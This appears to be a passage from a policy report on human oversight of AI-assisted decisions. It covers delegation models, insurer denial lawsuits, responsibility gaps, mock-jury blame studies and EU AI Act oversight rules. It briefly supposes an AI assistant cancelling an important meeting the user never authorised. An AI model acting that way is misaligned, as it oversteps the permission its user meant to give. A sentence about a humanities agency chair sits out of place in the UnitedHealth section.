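Studying a case takes effort, so the boss in the model weighs that effort against the likely gain. The gain is (1 − αe) × B, where B is the value of the boss's favourite project, α is the share of that value the boss can expect from the adviser's favourite, and e is the probability that the adviser is informed. If α is 0.9, the gain falls from 0.55B when the adviser is informed half the time to 0.19B when the adviser is informed 90 per cent of the time. An official who reads fewer files after the tool improves may therefore be responding sensibly to incentives, without any automation bias.

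In Aghion and Tirole's model, urgent decisions also get less scrutiny, and a boss with many subordinates learns less about each one's work. A firm can still benefit from overloading its bosses, because subordinates investigate more thoroughly when they expect nobody to overrule them. But a finished AI tool is no more accurate when nobody reads its output, so an employer that gives one reviewer 500 AI recommendations a day saves wages without getting better recommendations.

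*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to a firm that must give the final say to either an AI system or an employee. Investigating takes extra effort for the employee but not for the AI. Employees try harder when they have the final say, because the AI is then less likely to make their effort pointless. But they try less hard as the AI improves, whether or not they have the final say, and may "fall asleep at the wheel".

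A firm can therefore lose money by adding a mediocre AI. In the simplest version of the model, when the AI has the final say, the employee's chance of finding an answer equals the AI's chance of failing to find one. Suppose the employee's favourite option is worth 80 per cent as much to the firm as the best one. Without AI, the firm gets 0.8 of the possible value. With an AI that finds the best option half the time, it gets 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.7. The firm gains from adding the AI only if the AI finds the best option more than 75 per cent of the time.

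Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm might choose a less reliable AI, or one whose recommendations the employee dislikes, to keep the employee alert. The police software that inserts absurd sentences into draft reports relies on a similar idea. These results are theoretical, and real reviewers may also read files out of pride in their work. Still, the model is a reason to doubt that a purely formal right of approval will keep people attentive, because employees who expect the AI's answer to prevail gain little by looking for a better one.

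### Cigna's batch denials

In both models, someone who has the final say and knows the right answer is free to choose it. Lawsuits against US health insurers allege that reviewers had no time to find the right answer, or had reason to fear the consequences of giving it.

In one of these cases, the complaint alleges that doctors at the insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to deny claims in batches, at about one a second. The insurance industry critic Potter (2026) reports this allegation in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Cigna is fighting the case, which was still pending in September 2026.

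If it is accurate, the doctors could not have opened the files, and E was effectively zero. Even the official who signs 200 refusals a day has 144 seconds for each. How serious the problem is would depend on what the doctors had left to judge. A batch of duplicate bills raises no medical question. But if the claims depended on whether patients needed their treatment, the doctors would have signed medical judgements they had not made, which would be especially serious where the law reserves such decisions to physicians.

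### UnitedHealth and the 1 per cent target

More evidence is available about UnitedHealth, which was sued in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023. The lawsuit concerns Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

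The plaintiffs blame nH Predict, a tool built by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It predicts how many days of care a patient should need by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database. Internal documents described by Potter set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the predicted days, and staff who missed it risked discipline.

One per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. Even if the company averaged results over 50 such patients, ten extra days for one of them would use up the whole allowance. A target like this can take authority away from a reviewer who has read the entire file, because it gives the reviewer a personal reason to end the stay on the predicted day, even when they are sure the patient needs another fortnight. The acting chair of the US humanities agency also knew enough to object, yet he let others put his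 signature on the cancellations.

UnitedHealth calls the allegations "unfounded" and says its medical directors make the decisions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). In a 2023 statement quoted by the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025), a spokesperson said the tool was meant to help inform providers, families and other caregivers about the care a patient may need, and that the company does not use it to make coverage determinations.

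This reply is mainly about formal authority. A medical director may have signed every denial even if the prediction in practice determined when coverage ended. Better evidence of who decided would be how often the directors departed from the prediction, what they had read when they did so, and what happened to staff who missed the target.

### What a 90 per cent reversal rate shows

The complaint alleges that about 90 per cent of appealed denials were overturned, a figure that news reports and social media posts often give as nH Predict's error rate. It also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. On those figures, patients would appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18 of the appeals, but nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

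People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be much lower than 90 per cent. High reversal rates are also common elsewhere in Medicare Advantage. Potter reports that the private plans denied 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation in 2023. About 12 per cent of those denials were appealed, and more than 80 per cent of the appeals succeeded. The 90 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence about this tool, but it does suggest that many denials would have been overturned on review and that very few were reviewed.

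### A promise about who decides

In February 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed most of the claims. Judge John Tunheim held that federal Medicare law overrode them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing continue.

Those claims depend on UnitedHealthcare's own documents, which told members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions (Becker's Payer Issues, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). *AI in Insurance Coverage Decisions*, by the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary, advises insurers that any mismatch between such a promise and their actual workflow increases their legal risk. An accurate prediction would not answer these claims, because the insurer made its members a promise about who would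 decide.

The ruling did not establish that nH Predict had replaced the doctors. At that stage of a case, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim.

Since then the parties have fought over evidence. UnitedHealth wanted to limit the first stage to whether it had used the tool instead of physicians for the named plaintiffs, but a judge refused in September 2025. On 9 March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents on its AI-driven claims processes, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The order also covers internal records about whether the company designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. These records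 could show who made the decisions much more clearly than the signatures on the denials do.

In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs also make an unusual argument for damages. They argue that members overpaid for their insurance because the company used nH Predict instead of the review process it had promised. On this theory, even a member whose claim the company correctly refused could have lost money, so the limit to nominal damages in *Carey v. Piphus* would not apply.

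In August 2026, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which limits challenges to prices a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs replied that the request came more than a year too late.

No trial has yet tested the allegations. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify the case as a class action, and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a separate class action on similar facts.

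### When only disagreement needs a reason

An employer can shift authority to a tool without setting quotas or disciplining staff. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers in healthcare, finance and management about the AI systems they used. A recruiting director said the AI's recommendation had become the starting point for decisions. Agreeing with it required no explanation, but the director said, "If you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team."

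Lee and colleagues call AI in this position a "manager", even when it formally only makes recommendations. They call it an "assistant" when evaluating and overriding its output is part of the worker's normal job. A radiologist in the study, for example, said that doctors "make the final call". The label depends on what the workplace expects, so two employers could give identical software very different amounts of authority.

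The study also identified a third role, the "arbiter", held by bank staff who had to explain to customers why an automated system had approved or refused their loans. Some staff knew that a customer's bankruptcy had followed a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance, but the system gave them little opportunity to add that context or change the result.

Workers did not always obey the AI "manager". Crew members at one chain followed its assignments for a while after an inspection, then went back to their own arrangements. An employer may have good reasons to expect compliance. A supply chain analyst complained that ignoring the system's output "breaks everything for everyone else", which is a fair point about a shared schedule but would be a poor reason to discourage a doctor from departing from a prediction about one patient.

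With only 16 participants, the study cannot show how common each role is. Each role came mainly from one industry, so some differences between roles may reflect healthcare, banking or management work in general. Lee and colleagues interviewed only workers, not the people who designed the systems or decided to introduce them.

### Thresholds, prompts and missing caveats

Managers and vendors can settle many outcomes before a reviewer opens a file. Suppose a benefits office gives each of 10,000 claims a fraud score from 0 to 100 and investigates those above 80. 'Above 80' covers 300 claims, and another 600 score between 70 and 80. If a manager lowers the threshold to 70, the office will investigate those 600 as well. The manager has then chosen which claims come under suspicion, although caseworkers still decide what to do about each one they receive. A vendor could cause the same change with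 an update that raises every score by ten points.

The wording of a prompt can have a similar effect. A tool told to list the reasons for refusing an application will give the official a different picture from one told to list the arguments on both sides. The official may weigh the document carefully without knowing what the tool was told to do.

Even when every contributor works competently, the signatory may not receive the information they need. In *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, Hill (2026) describes an analyst who writes a careful assessment, an AI system that summarises it accurately, and a manager who turns the summary into a briefing for an executive. If the analyst's assumptions or doubts disappear along the way, the executive approves something the analyst would have qualified.

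Hill calls the resulting difference between what the executive needs to know and what the executive can see the "formation–authorisation gap". His account is theoretical, but it implies that explaining the AI model would not be enough. An executive could receive a perfect explanation of the model and still not know that the analyst had doubted the sales forecast. But a one-page briefing on an opaque model's output could be adequate if it included the important doubts and the model's test results.

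### Approving an agent's actions in advance

AI *agents* are systems that carry out tasks themselves, such as sending messages or making payments, often in many steps. Asking a person to approve every step would remove much of the benefit of using an agent. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) notes that repeated approval requests burden users. Passing a decision to a person also achieves little if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. Organisations may therefore approve certain kinds of action in advance.

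Suppose a council lets an AI agent agree payment plans for unpaid parking fines. The finance manager allows it to approve plans of up to six months for debts under £500 and requires it to ask about anything larger. No employee then decides the smaller cases individually, and the manager made the important decision when the council adopted the limits.

The manager can still check the agent's log and cancel a plan, but by then cancelling costs money. If reversing a plan takes £40 of staff time, a manager concerned only with money will leave alone any mistake that costs the council less than £40. Aghion and Tirole call this arrangement "contingent delegation". The boss lets the subordinate act without prior approval and steps in afterwards only when the stakes justify it. This works badly for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person. Zheng and colleagues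 therefore suggest stronger authorisation for costly, risky or hard-to-reverse actions, and broader delegation for routine ones.

Advance permission need not create an accountability gap. A manager who has the legal power to set an AI system's limits, spends an afternoon on them and can explain them has exercised more judgement than one who clicks "approve" 300 times a day. But many permissions are vaguer. Mirsky and colleagues discuss a personal assistant that organises someone's week. The user may be happy for it to move a routine appointment but not to cancel an important meeting, and may never have told it so. If the assistant cancels the meeting, it uses calendar access that the user granted, but the user did not decide to cancel.

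The power to change the permissions also matters. If an engineer raises the council's limit from £500 to £5,000 to clear a backlog, the engineer takes thousands of future decisions away from staff. Zheng and colleagues treat changing an authorisation rule as an action that only an authorised person may take.

Even careful limits can fetter the council's discretion in unusual cases. A debtor who owes £300 and has just left hospital may need a year to pay, although the rule allows only six months. The council can tell the agent to refer exceptional cases to an employee, but the agent has to recognise them. If it misses the debtor's explanation and offers the standard plan, the employee with the power to make an exception will never see the request.

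## Who is held responsible afterwards?

When a decision made with AI does harm, a court or an employer can often punish someone or make them pay, even if nobody can show who made the decision. An insurer might compensate a patient without finding out whether a doctor opened the file. An employer might discipline a reviewer who had no real chance of catching the mistake.

### Can there be harm with nobody to blame?

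*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between real alternatives. A manufacturer normally passes control to the operator through the instructions. For example, the owner of a candle is responsible if it burns down a house in ordinary use, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

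Machines that keep learning in use make it harder to hold an operator or manufacturer responsible. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making her miss an important meeting. No operator told the lift to do this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias concludes that nobody can justly be blamed.

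Unpredictability alone does not establish this conclusion. Dog owners cannot predict each bite, but many people would still blame them for keeping a dangerous dog. So Matthias also has to show that choosing to use an unpredictable machine does not make someone responsible for the results. He accepts that a manufacturer may be at fault for not warning buyers, but treats that as a separate issue. He also thinks society cannot do without such machines. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) takes the stricter view that the person an AI agent acts for is morally accountable for it, even if their oversight was only a formality.

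Matthias also assumes that human supervision is impossible or too expensive. One of his examples is a cancer-diagnosis system for remote areas that have no experienced pathologist. This assumption fits poorly with a benefits office that employs a qualified official but allows only 2.4 minutes per file. The employer created this lack of control and could end it by hiring more staff.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that Matthias described only one of four problems, and that systems which do not learn can cause them too:

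- In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame for a harm because everyone involved has a legitimate excuse.
- In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their own actions to each other, as when a doctor cannot give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis.
- In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from a public agency, for instance because its discretion has moved to outside data analysts.
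- In an active responsibility gap, the people who design or use AI are not aware of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

This account holds only if the four gaps can occur separately, so that closing one can leave another open. The office that issued 200 correct refusals is evidence that they can. No result was wrong, so nobody there is to blame for one, yet the official cannot explain a single refusal. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore warn against "legal solutionism", the hope that new liability rules alone will be enough.

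Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) denies that technology creates a gap, and argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can include new technological entities. This requires that blaming and demanding answers still serve their purposes when people direct them partly at a machine. Correcting a faulty model serves one purpose of blame, because it makes a repeat less likely, but it does not give a claimant an official's reasons. Even if Tigard is right about moral responsibility, the benefits office would still have an accountability gap.

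In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher accepts that the gaps exist but argues that some are welcome. A doctor might be relieved, for example, if a machine chose which of two equally sick patients got the last hospital bed. The other patient's family could still reasonably ask who decided to let a machine choose.

### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, blaming the nearest human protects the system and the organisation behind it.

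*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers a case in which an AI agent proposes freezing borrowers' accounts and a reviewer approves 300 proposals a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves 96 seconds for each. The book argues that such a reviewer lacks the information and authority to prevent a bad freeze, so responsibility stays with the lender. It adds that no court has yet divided responsibility between an organisation that uses an AI agent and the person who reviews the agent's work.

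Physicians interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said that responsibility ultimately remained with them, although they do not control how AI systems work. In *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, a doctor in the UK who signs treatment orders asked how much of the blame for wrong advice "falls on the developers".

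The term does not fit everyone who takes the blame. The Gujarat tax officer who cited invented rulings could have looked them up before issuing the order, so holding him responsible was not obviously unfair. Whether blame is fair depends on what the person could have found out and changed at the time.

Reviewers with no real choice may not feel responsible for a decision, even if they are formally responsible for it. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. A support system greyed out unsafe actions, so each participant had six, four, two or one available. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants with one option felt less responsible than the others, even though they could have rejected that option. They had also made the most accurate decisions in the first nine emergencies,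 because the system never greyed out the right action.

Participants with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. An employer could exploit this by adding a second option that is never sensible. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices", which could make a reviewer feel responsible without giving them more control.

### How observers divide the blame

Managers sometimes blame the tool instead of an employee. In 2020 Stanford's medical centre included only seven of its more than 1,300 resident physicians in the first round of COVID-19 vaccinations, but included some administrators and remote workers. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* reports that the centre's leaders apologised and attributed the oversight to "very complex algorithms".

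Many people are willing to blame software. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. Participants blamed the AI more than the user. The experiment compared only those two, so it does not show how much participants would have blamed the company that built the system.

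Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases and divide the fault between the victim, the user who had prompted the AI system, the company that deployed it and the system itself. About 36 per cent gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

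Three participants started with the same percentages in a case about a leaked manuscript but moved the AI's share in different ways:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| First participant's revision | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Second participant's revision | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Third participant's revision | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The first participant gave the AI's whole share to the company, and the second divided it among the others in proportion to their existing shares. The third increased the victim's and the user's shares and reduced the company's. Many US states reduce a victim's compensation by the victim's share of fault, so on a loss of $100,000, the third participant's revision would cut the award from $90,000 to $75,000.

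In 71 of the 97 cases where participants had blamed the AI (73 per cent), some of that blame moved to the victim or the user. This count assumes that the company should bear all the AI's fault. If proportional increases do not count, the figure falls to 26 of 95 (27 per cent). The lower figure is better evidence that people shift blame onto individuals, but some participants may have changed their minds for other reasons, and the experiment had no comparison group that repeated the task with the AI still on the list. The experiment also tests the crumple zone only indirectly, because the users in these cases were not employees whose job was to review AI outputs.

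In healthcare, individual professionals seem to take most of the blame. *From Assistance to Autonomy* summarises surveys in which the public mainly held physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians more often blamed developers and institutions.

### Jurors and doctors who disagree with AI

In a mock-jury experiment described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), participants judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed more harshly when an AI system had detected it. Just over 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when the case involved no AI, compared with half when the AI had also missed the bleed.

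Blame also depends on whether the human examines the case before seeing the AI's output. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who found no bleed in a scan that an AI system had flagged. Nearly 75 per cent thought the radiologist had failed in their duty when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist read it both before and after. The diagnosis was the same in both cases, so jurors apparently gave credit for the independent reading.

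Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 1,202 Americans about a doctor whose cancer patient came to harm after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and the doctor had either followed or rejected the advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7. Their average ratings were:

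| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

For either dose, having the AI's support raised the rating by 0.42 points. Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise the larger gap between 5.45 and 4.74, but that gap also reflects the dose, because a doctor who rejected standard advice gave an unusual one. The study also included 248 German physicians, since German courts rely heavily on medical experts. They too rated a doctor who rejected standard advice below one who followed it (5.31 against 6.03). A doctor worried about being sued therefore has some reason to agree with the tool when unsure.

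### The organisation, the vendor or the employee

Courts and regulators often start with the organisation that used the tool. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable because its website chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, much as the court in the humanities grants case refused to let the government blame ChatGPT.

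The UK's data protection regulator took a similar position on AI agents in October 2026, warning that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data even when an AI system acts autonomously (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*). In Connecticut, a law in force since 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

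Under these rules, the injured person does not have to work out which employee did what. But a company can pay the damages as a cost of automation and still have nobody reading the outputs.

The company that built the tool may be liable too. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its algorithm had discriminated against him on those grounds (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. On this theory, a vendor can be liable for discrimination when its software screens out applicants for an employer, and the claim is stronger the more the software decides.

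Workday argues that it supplies software and made none of the hiring decisions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company says each customer switches on and configures the features. An employer could reply that it only followed the software's rankings, in which case nobody would admit to rejecting the applicant.

The court is still some way from deciding whether Workday's tools discriminated. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company. On 10 November Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request to sue on behalf of potentially millions of applicants. It also asked the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people with age discrimination claims, arguing that no evidence shows its AI scored them.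 A hearing is due on 9 March 2027, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

Nguyen and colleagues explain that a 2026 Colorado law divides liability for discriminatory automated decisions between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed.

Organisations can also hold individual staff responsible through discipline or internal rules. A hospital in Shenzhen, described in *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward*, holds clinicians liable for harm if they override a correct AI recommendation or skip the required checks. Developers are liable for proven design flaws. If the AI and the clinician were both wrong, the hospital, the developer and independent experts decide how to divide the liability.

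### What European claimants have to prove

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to adapt civil procedure to the difficulty of proving claims about AI. According to Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on liability for human oversight, the Commission withdrew the proposal on 11 February 2025 and has no successor planned.

Claimants who allege careless use of AI must therefore rely mainly on national law, which usually requires them to prove that somebody was at fault and that the fault caused their loss. The defendant holds most of the evidence, including the tool's settings and the log of which documents the reviewer opened.

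Token review makes causation especially hard to prove. Suppose an insurer's doctor signs a refusal after two seconds. The patient has to show that the doctor did not read the file and that a doctor who had read it would probably have approved the treatment. The patient cannot prove the second point if the refusal was correct.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must bring into national law by 9 December 2026, helps with part of the problem. It includes duties to disclose evidence and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in some cases, such as when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The producer is strictly liable, so the claimant need not prove negligence. But the claim still requires a defective product and a type of harm that the directive covers, such as physical injury. Someone who was not offered a job interview because a recruiter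 accepted an AI tool's ranking without checking it would have no claim under the directive if the tool worked properly, and a lost interview is not a type of harm it covers.

### Would heavier penalties make reviewers more careful?

A penalty may make reviewers read more carefully, but it may also make them avoid the tool or agree with it to protect themselves. The effect depends largely on what triggers the penalty.

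The Shenzhen rule makes it legally safer for clinicians to agree with the AI. A clinician who overrides a correct recommendation is fully liable, while one who accepts a wrong recommendation shares the liability. Suppose a clinician disagrees with the AI, one of them must be right, and the clinician's share would be half. A clinician who cared only about liability would override the AI only if its chance of being right was below one in three, but the patient would benefit from an override whenever that chance was below one in two.

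Penalising workers for relying on AI causes the opposite error, too little reliance. *Barriers to AI Adoption* models a worker who compares confidence in their own answer with the AI's accuracy. Suppose the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, and the penalty for relying on it matters as much to the worker as ten percentage points of accuracy. The worker will ignore the AI whenever they are more than 70 per cent confident, although following it would be better until their confidence reached 80 per cent. The model treats the worker's confidence as fixed, so it cannot show whether a penalty would make someone study the case more carefully.

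*Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* notes that physicians could be liable for following a flawed AI recommendation and, as AI becomes part of standard care, for ignoring a good one. Equal penalties for the two mistakes would remove the bias toward following or ignoring the AI, but a physician afraid of being penalized might still pass every difficult case to a colleague.

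Bauer's formal model deals with penalties for companies rather than individual reviewers. In the model, a company sells human oversight of AI to clients who cannot tell whether its experts could step in effectively when the AI fails. A capable company can prove itself by promising a large payment if things go wrong, because a less capable company could not safely make the same promise.

The promised payment has to exceed the client's loss because the client cannot always prove a failure. If a failure costs £100,000 and the client can prove it half the time, the payment must be at least £200,000 to cover the loss on average. The company must also have the money, and courts must be willing to enforce the promise. Proof is harder when the checker and the AI use the same underlying model, because they tend to share its errors.

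English courts can enforce a payment above the actual loss if it protects a legitimate interest and is not out of all proportion to that interest. Bauer argues that low penalties can perpetuate themselves. If courts enforce payments only up to the actual loss, no company can prove its oversight is real, so clients will not pay for it and courts will see no legitimate interest to protect.

This result depends on strong assumptions. Courts in the model recognise the interest once they see that such promises can work, but Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, knows of no court that has recognised it. He also calibrated the model's main numbers instead of estimating them from data. The model shows how penalties could help clients find good oversight, but not how they would change a reviewer's behaviour, because each company's ability is fixed before it makes a promise.

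*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) analyses experimental results from 96 Chinese physicians, 24 in each of four groups, who diagnosed ten written cases before and after seeing advice from GPT-5.2. Physicians told that they bore full responsibility gave the right final diagnosis 59.6 per cent of the time, compared with 59.2 per cent in the control group. Those told that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers were right 49.6 per cent of the time, though this drop could be due to chance.

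A fourth group received reminders of their responsibility when they disagreed with the AI, and scored 71.7 per cent. They also changed their diagnoses more often than the control group, so the reminders may have worked partly by getting them to accept good advice. The trial had too few physicians to rule out that full responsibility raised or lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points. No one faced a lawsuit or a disciplinary hearing, so the trial tested the effect of telling physicians that they were responsible, not of punishing them for mistakes.

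## What do laws require of organisations that use AI in decisions?

Liability rules mostly take effect after a decision has harmed someone, but other laws set out in advance how organisations must test an AI tool, who must oversee it and what records to keep. The broadest of these is the EU's AI Act, although its main duties for decisions about people do not start until December 2027. Canada and the United States have narrower rules.

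### Which tools the AI Act covers

The Act's strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems. Annex III of the Act lists specific high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. It covers tools that rank job applicants, score people's credit, assess eligibility for essential public benefits or help officials examine asylum claims. Some duties fall on the *provider*, usually the company that built the system, and others on the deployer.

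Adding a human reviewer does not stop an AI tool from being classified as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that classification depends on what the tool is for, which a reviewer does not change. Unlike under Article 22 of the GDPR, a company therefore cannot avoid the rules by employing a clerk to confirm 500 refusals a day.

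A provider can still exempt a tool that poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. The tool must also carry out a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment (Kowalski, 2026, *AI Act*). Tools that profile people can never be exempt. Providers judge for themselves whether a tool qualifies, but must register exempt tools in an EU database.

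The exemption for preparatory work could leave unread AI outputs outside the rules. A vendor might describe a tool that summarises asylum interviews as preparatory, but under the draft guidelines a tool loses the exemption if its output materially influences the examination of an individual case. A summary that a caseworker reads instead of the transcript would surely do that. The guidelines are not binding, and Kowalski expected the final version by the end of 2026.

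Annex III also leaves out many decisions. Cancelling humanities grants does not obviously match any use on the list, so a European agency that copied DOGE's method might have none of the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

According to the European Commission, an organisation that turns a general chatbot to a listed high-risk use can become legally responsible as a provider. The 2026 amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the original company to help by providing documentation, information about known failures and technical access. But the company does not have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. A council that ignored that condition and asked the chatbot to rank benefit claims could have a provider's duties for a model it cannot inspect.

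Even experienced companies can struggle to get the technical details they need to prove that an AI tool complies with the law. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with an Italian bank on a checklist for hiring tools that contain another company's language model. They warn that a tool's provider may lack these details, and that the employer may then find it hard to oversee the tool.

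### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor how it is working
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A hospital that assigns a trainee to oversee an AI tool does not comply if the trainee is not allowed to use the tool's override button.

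These articles only partly address sole reliance. Neither sets a minimum time per case. A regulator could argue that an official with 2.4 minutes per file lacks the necessary support, but the employer could reply that the Act does not mention time.

The articles also concern oversight of a system, which is different from deciding each case. An overseer might monitor the results of thousands of benefit claims and step in when the refusal rate jumps. That could catch a faulty update that no caseworker would notice, but a claimant's letter about a hospital stay might still never be read by a person.

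The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The second confirmation helps only if each person examines the evidence, as with Uber's two-employee rule.

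Bauer points out that a regulator can easily see whether a company appointed and trained an overseer, but not whether that person could correct a wrong output. Appointing and training someone is therefore a poor substitute for the ability Article 14 requires. Training certificates do not show this ability, as he argues, but a regulator would learn considerably more about it by rechecking a sample of the outputs the overseer accepted.

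Article 26 partly corrects a mismatch of authority. An insurer that disciplines reviewers for departing from a predicted discharge date would struggle to claim that those reviewers have authority over the prediction. But the article covers authority to overrule the tool, not legal power to decide the case. An agency could give a capable overseer full power over the software and still leave the decision to someone with no statutory power to make it.

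### What the logs and explanations would show

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The logs should help people spot risks and monitor how the system works. The Act does not require logs to name the reviewer, except for remote identification systems, whose logs must identify the people who verified each match. It also does not require a record of which documents the reviewer opened.

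A log could therefore show that the tool recommended refusal at 10.14 and that the office refused the claim at 10.16, but not whether anyone had read the claimant's statement. Many disputes also last longer than six months. In a case as slow as the French drivers' complaint against Uber, an employer that deleted its logs after six months would have none left to show the regulator.

AI agents make such records harder to interpret. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to use a system, but not what legal authority it acted under or whether anyone validly granted that authority. They propose registering each agent to a person or organisation legally responsible for it. Registration would help an investigator find someone to answer for the agent's actions, but would not show that this person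 considered a particular case.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. On request, the deployer must clearly explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when such a system is used to make or help make decisions about them.

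The right applies even when a human reviewed the case, so it avoids the sharp cutoff in data protection law, where human review can end the protection. It would also be awkward for the office that signed 200 correct refusals, because to describe the system's role honestly, the office would have to say that the tool wrote the letter and the official signed it unread. A claimant would learn far more from that than from the reasons in the letter.

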